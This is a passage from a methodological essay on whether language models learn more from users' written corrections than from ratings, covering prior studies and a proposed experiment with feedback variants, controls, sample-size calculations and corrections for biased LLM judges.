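Comments that reflect only one user's wishes seem to be common. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to identify feedback that would improve the answer for other users, only 47.9% qualified. People who checked 165 of the model's decisions agreed with 86% of them. Liu and colleagues didn't filter feedback this way, so many of their training examples may have reflected one person's wishes. They also used software to find the comments, and in a test on full conversations, only 61% of what it marked as feedback actually was feedback.

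These problems could explain the lower WildBench scores even if the judge was unbiased, although GPT-4 might also have graded polished style above correct content. SLIFT got better results after separating personal and unhelpful points from general corrections, which also suggests that comments need sorting before training.

The casual wording of users' comments may be less of a problem. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* compares training on comments written in the style of ordinary users and in the style of professional reviewers. Training on the user-style comments raised accuracy in mathematics by 5.8 points over the base model, only 2.5 points less than training on the reviewer-style ones. But GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds together, so the experiment tested style and precision, not what real users know.

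On balance, accurate comments help models revise a response, though LLM judges can understate that benefit. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the same to hold in training, but they didn't train any models on the feedback. It is still unknown whether a model learns more from real comments, with the false and personal ones removed, than from ratings.

### A test a developer can run

A developer can answer this question for a particular product, starting with responses that users both rated and commented on. Someone should check each comment's claims and set aside those that apply only to the person who wrote them. Each remaining comment then gets four versions, with similar wording and format. For the contract summary, they might be:

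- "The response has a problem."
- "The response has the wrong notice period."
- "The response has the wrong notice period. It should be 60 days, not 30."
- A comment of similar length about some other response.

The last version is a control. If it works as well as the full correction, the improvement didn't come from what users wrote about these responses.

Before training, the developer should have the model revise the responses with each version of the feedback and with none. This shows whether the model can use a correction placed in its prompt. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that models resist external feedback. Tests ruled out the models' confidence, their familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as causes, and the reasons remain unclear. If the revisions don't reflect the comments, poor results after training won't show that the comments were worthless.

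The developer can then train one copy of the model on each version. Self-distillation suits this test because any of the four texts can replace the comment without other changes to the method. All copies should have the same starting point, responses and number of training steps. The developer should also repeat each run a few times, since chance affects training as well as testing. Liu and colleagues trained most of their models five times for this reason.

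A separate comparison should use all the ratings the product has collected, with the best available method for ratings, such as KTO. In the earlier example, the same traffic produced 31,200 ratings and 390 comments, or 80 ratings for every comment. Even if a model learns more from a comment than from a rating of the same response, it might learn more from 80 ratings than from one comment. A comparison on equal numbers of responses can't test this.

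All the models should then answer new requests without feedback. The mix of contracts suggested earlier would work for testing the notice period, with the right answers taken from the termination clauses. A program can check the dates and count the sentences. A model might get the date right but write worse summaries, so people should also compare the summaries as a whole, without knowing which model wrote them.

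Testing two models on the same contracts reduces the number needed. If b is the share of contracts that only the first model gets right and c the share that only the second gets right, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + c) / (b − c)²

contracts. If the model trained on corrections alone is right on 10% of them and the model trained on ratings alone is right on 5%, the developer needs about 470. With separate contracts for each model, and accuracies of 85% and 80%, it would take about 900 per model.

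An LLM judge that decides whether answers are right should see the verified correction or the relevant clause, but that may not be enough. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) finds that judges often fail to follow a reference answer that conflicts with what they learned in training. The experiments used deliberately wrong reference answers, so the problem may be smaller for a clause from a real contract.

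People should therefore label a sample of the answers to measure the judge's errors. Let h be the share of right answers that the judge accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these two rates into its estimates of a model's performance. The simplest correction is

true share right = (share accepted − f) / (h − f).

The developer should measure h and f separately for each model, because the judge may be biased against one of them. Suppose the judge accepts 70% of the answers from both models and 30% of the wrong answers from each. It accepts 90% of the right answers from the model trained on ratings, but only 80% from the model trained on corrections. The true shares of right answers are then (0.70 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 67% for ratings and (0.70 − 0.30) / 0.50 = 80% for corrections. The judge's scores would be tied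 even though the true shares differ by 13 points.

The results can also guide what feedback the product collects. If models learn as much from a label for the problem as from the full correction, a menu of reasons may be enough, and users won't have to write anything. If only the full correction helps, the product should prompt users to write what the response should have said.
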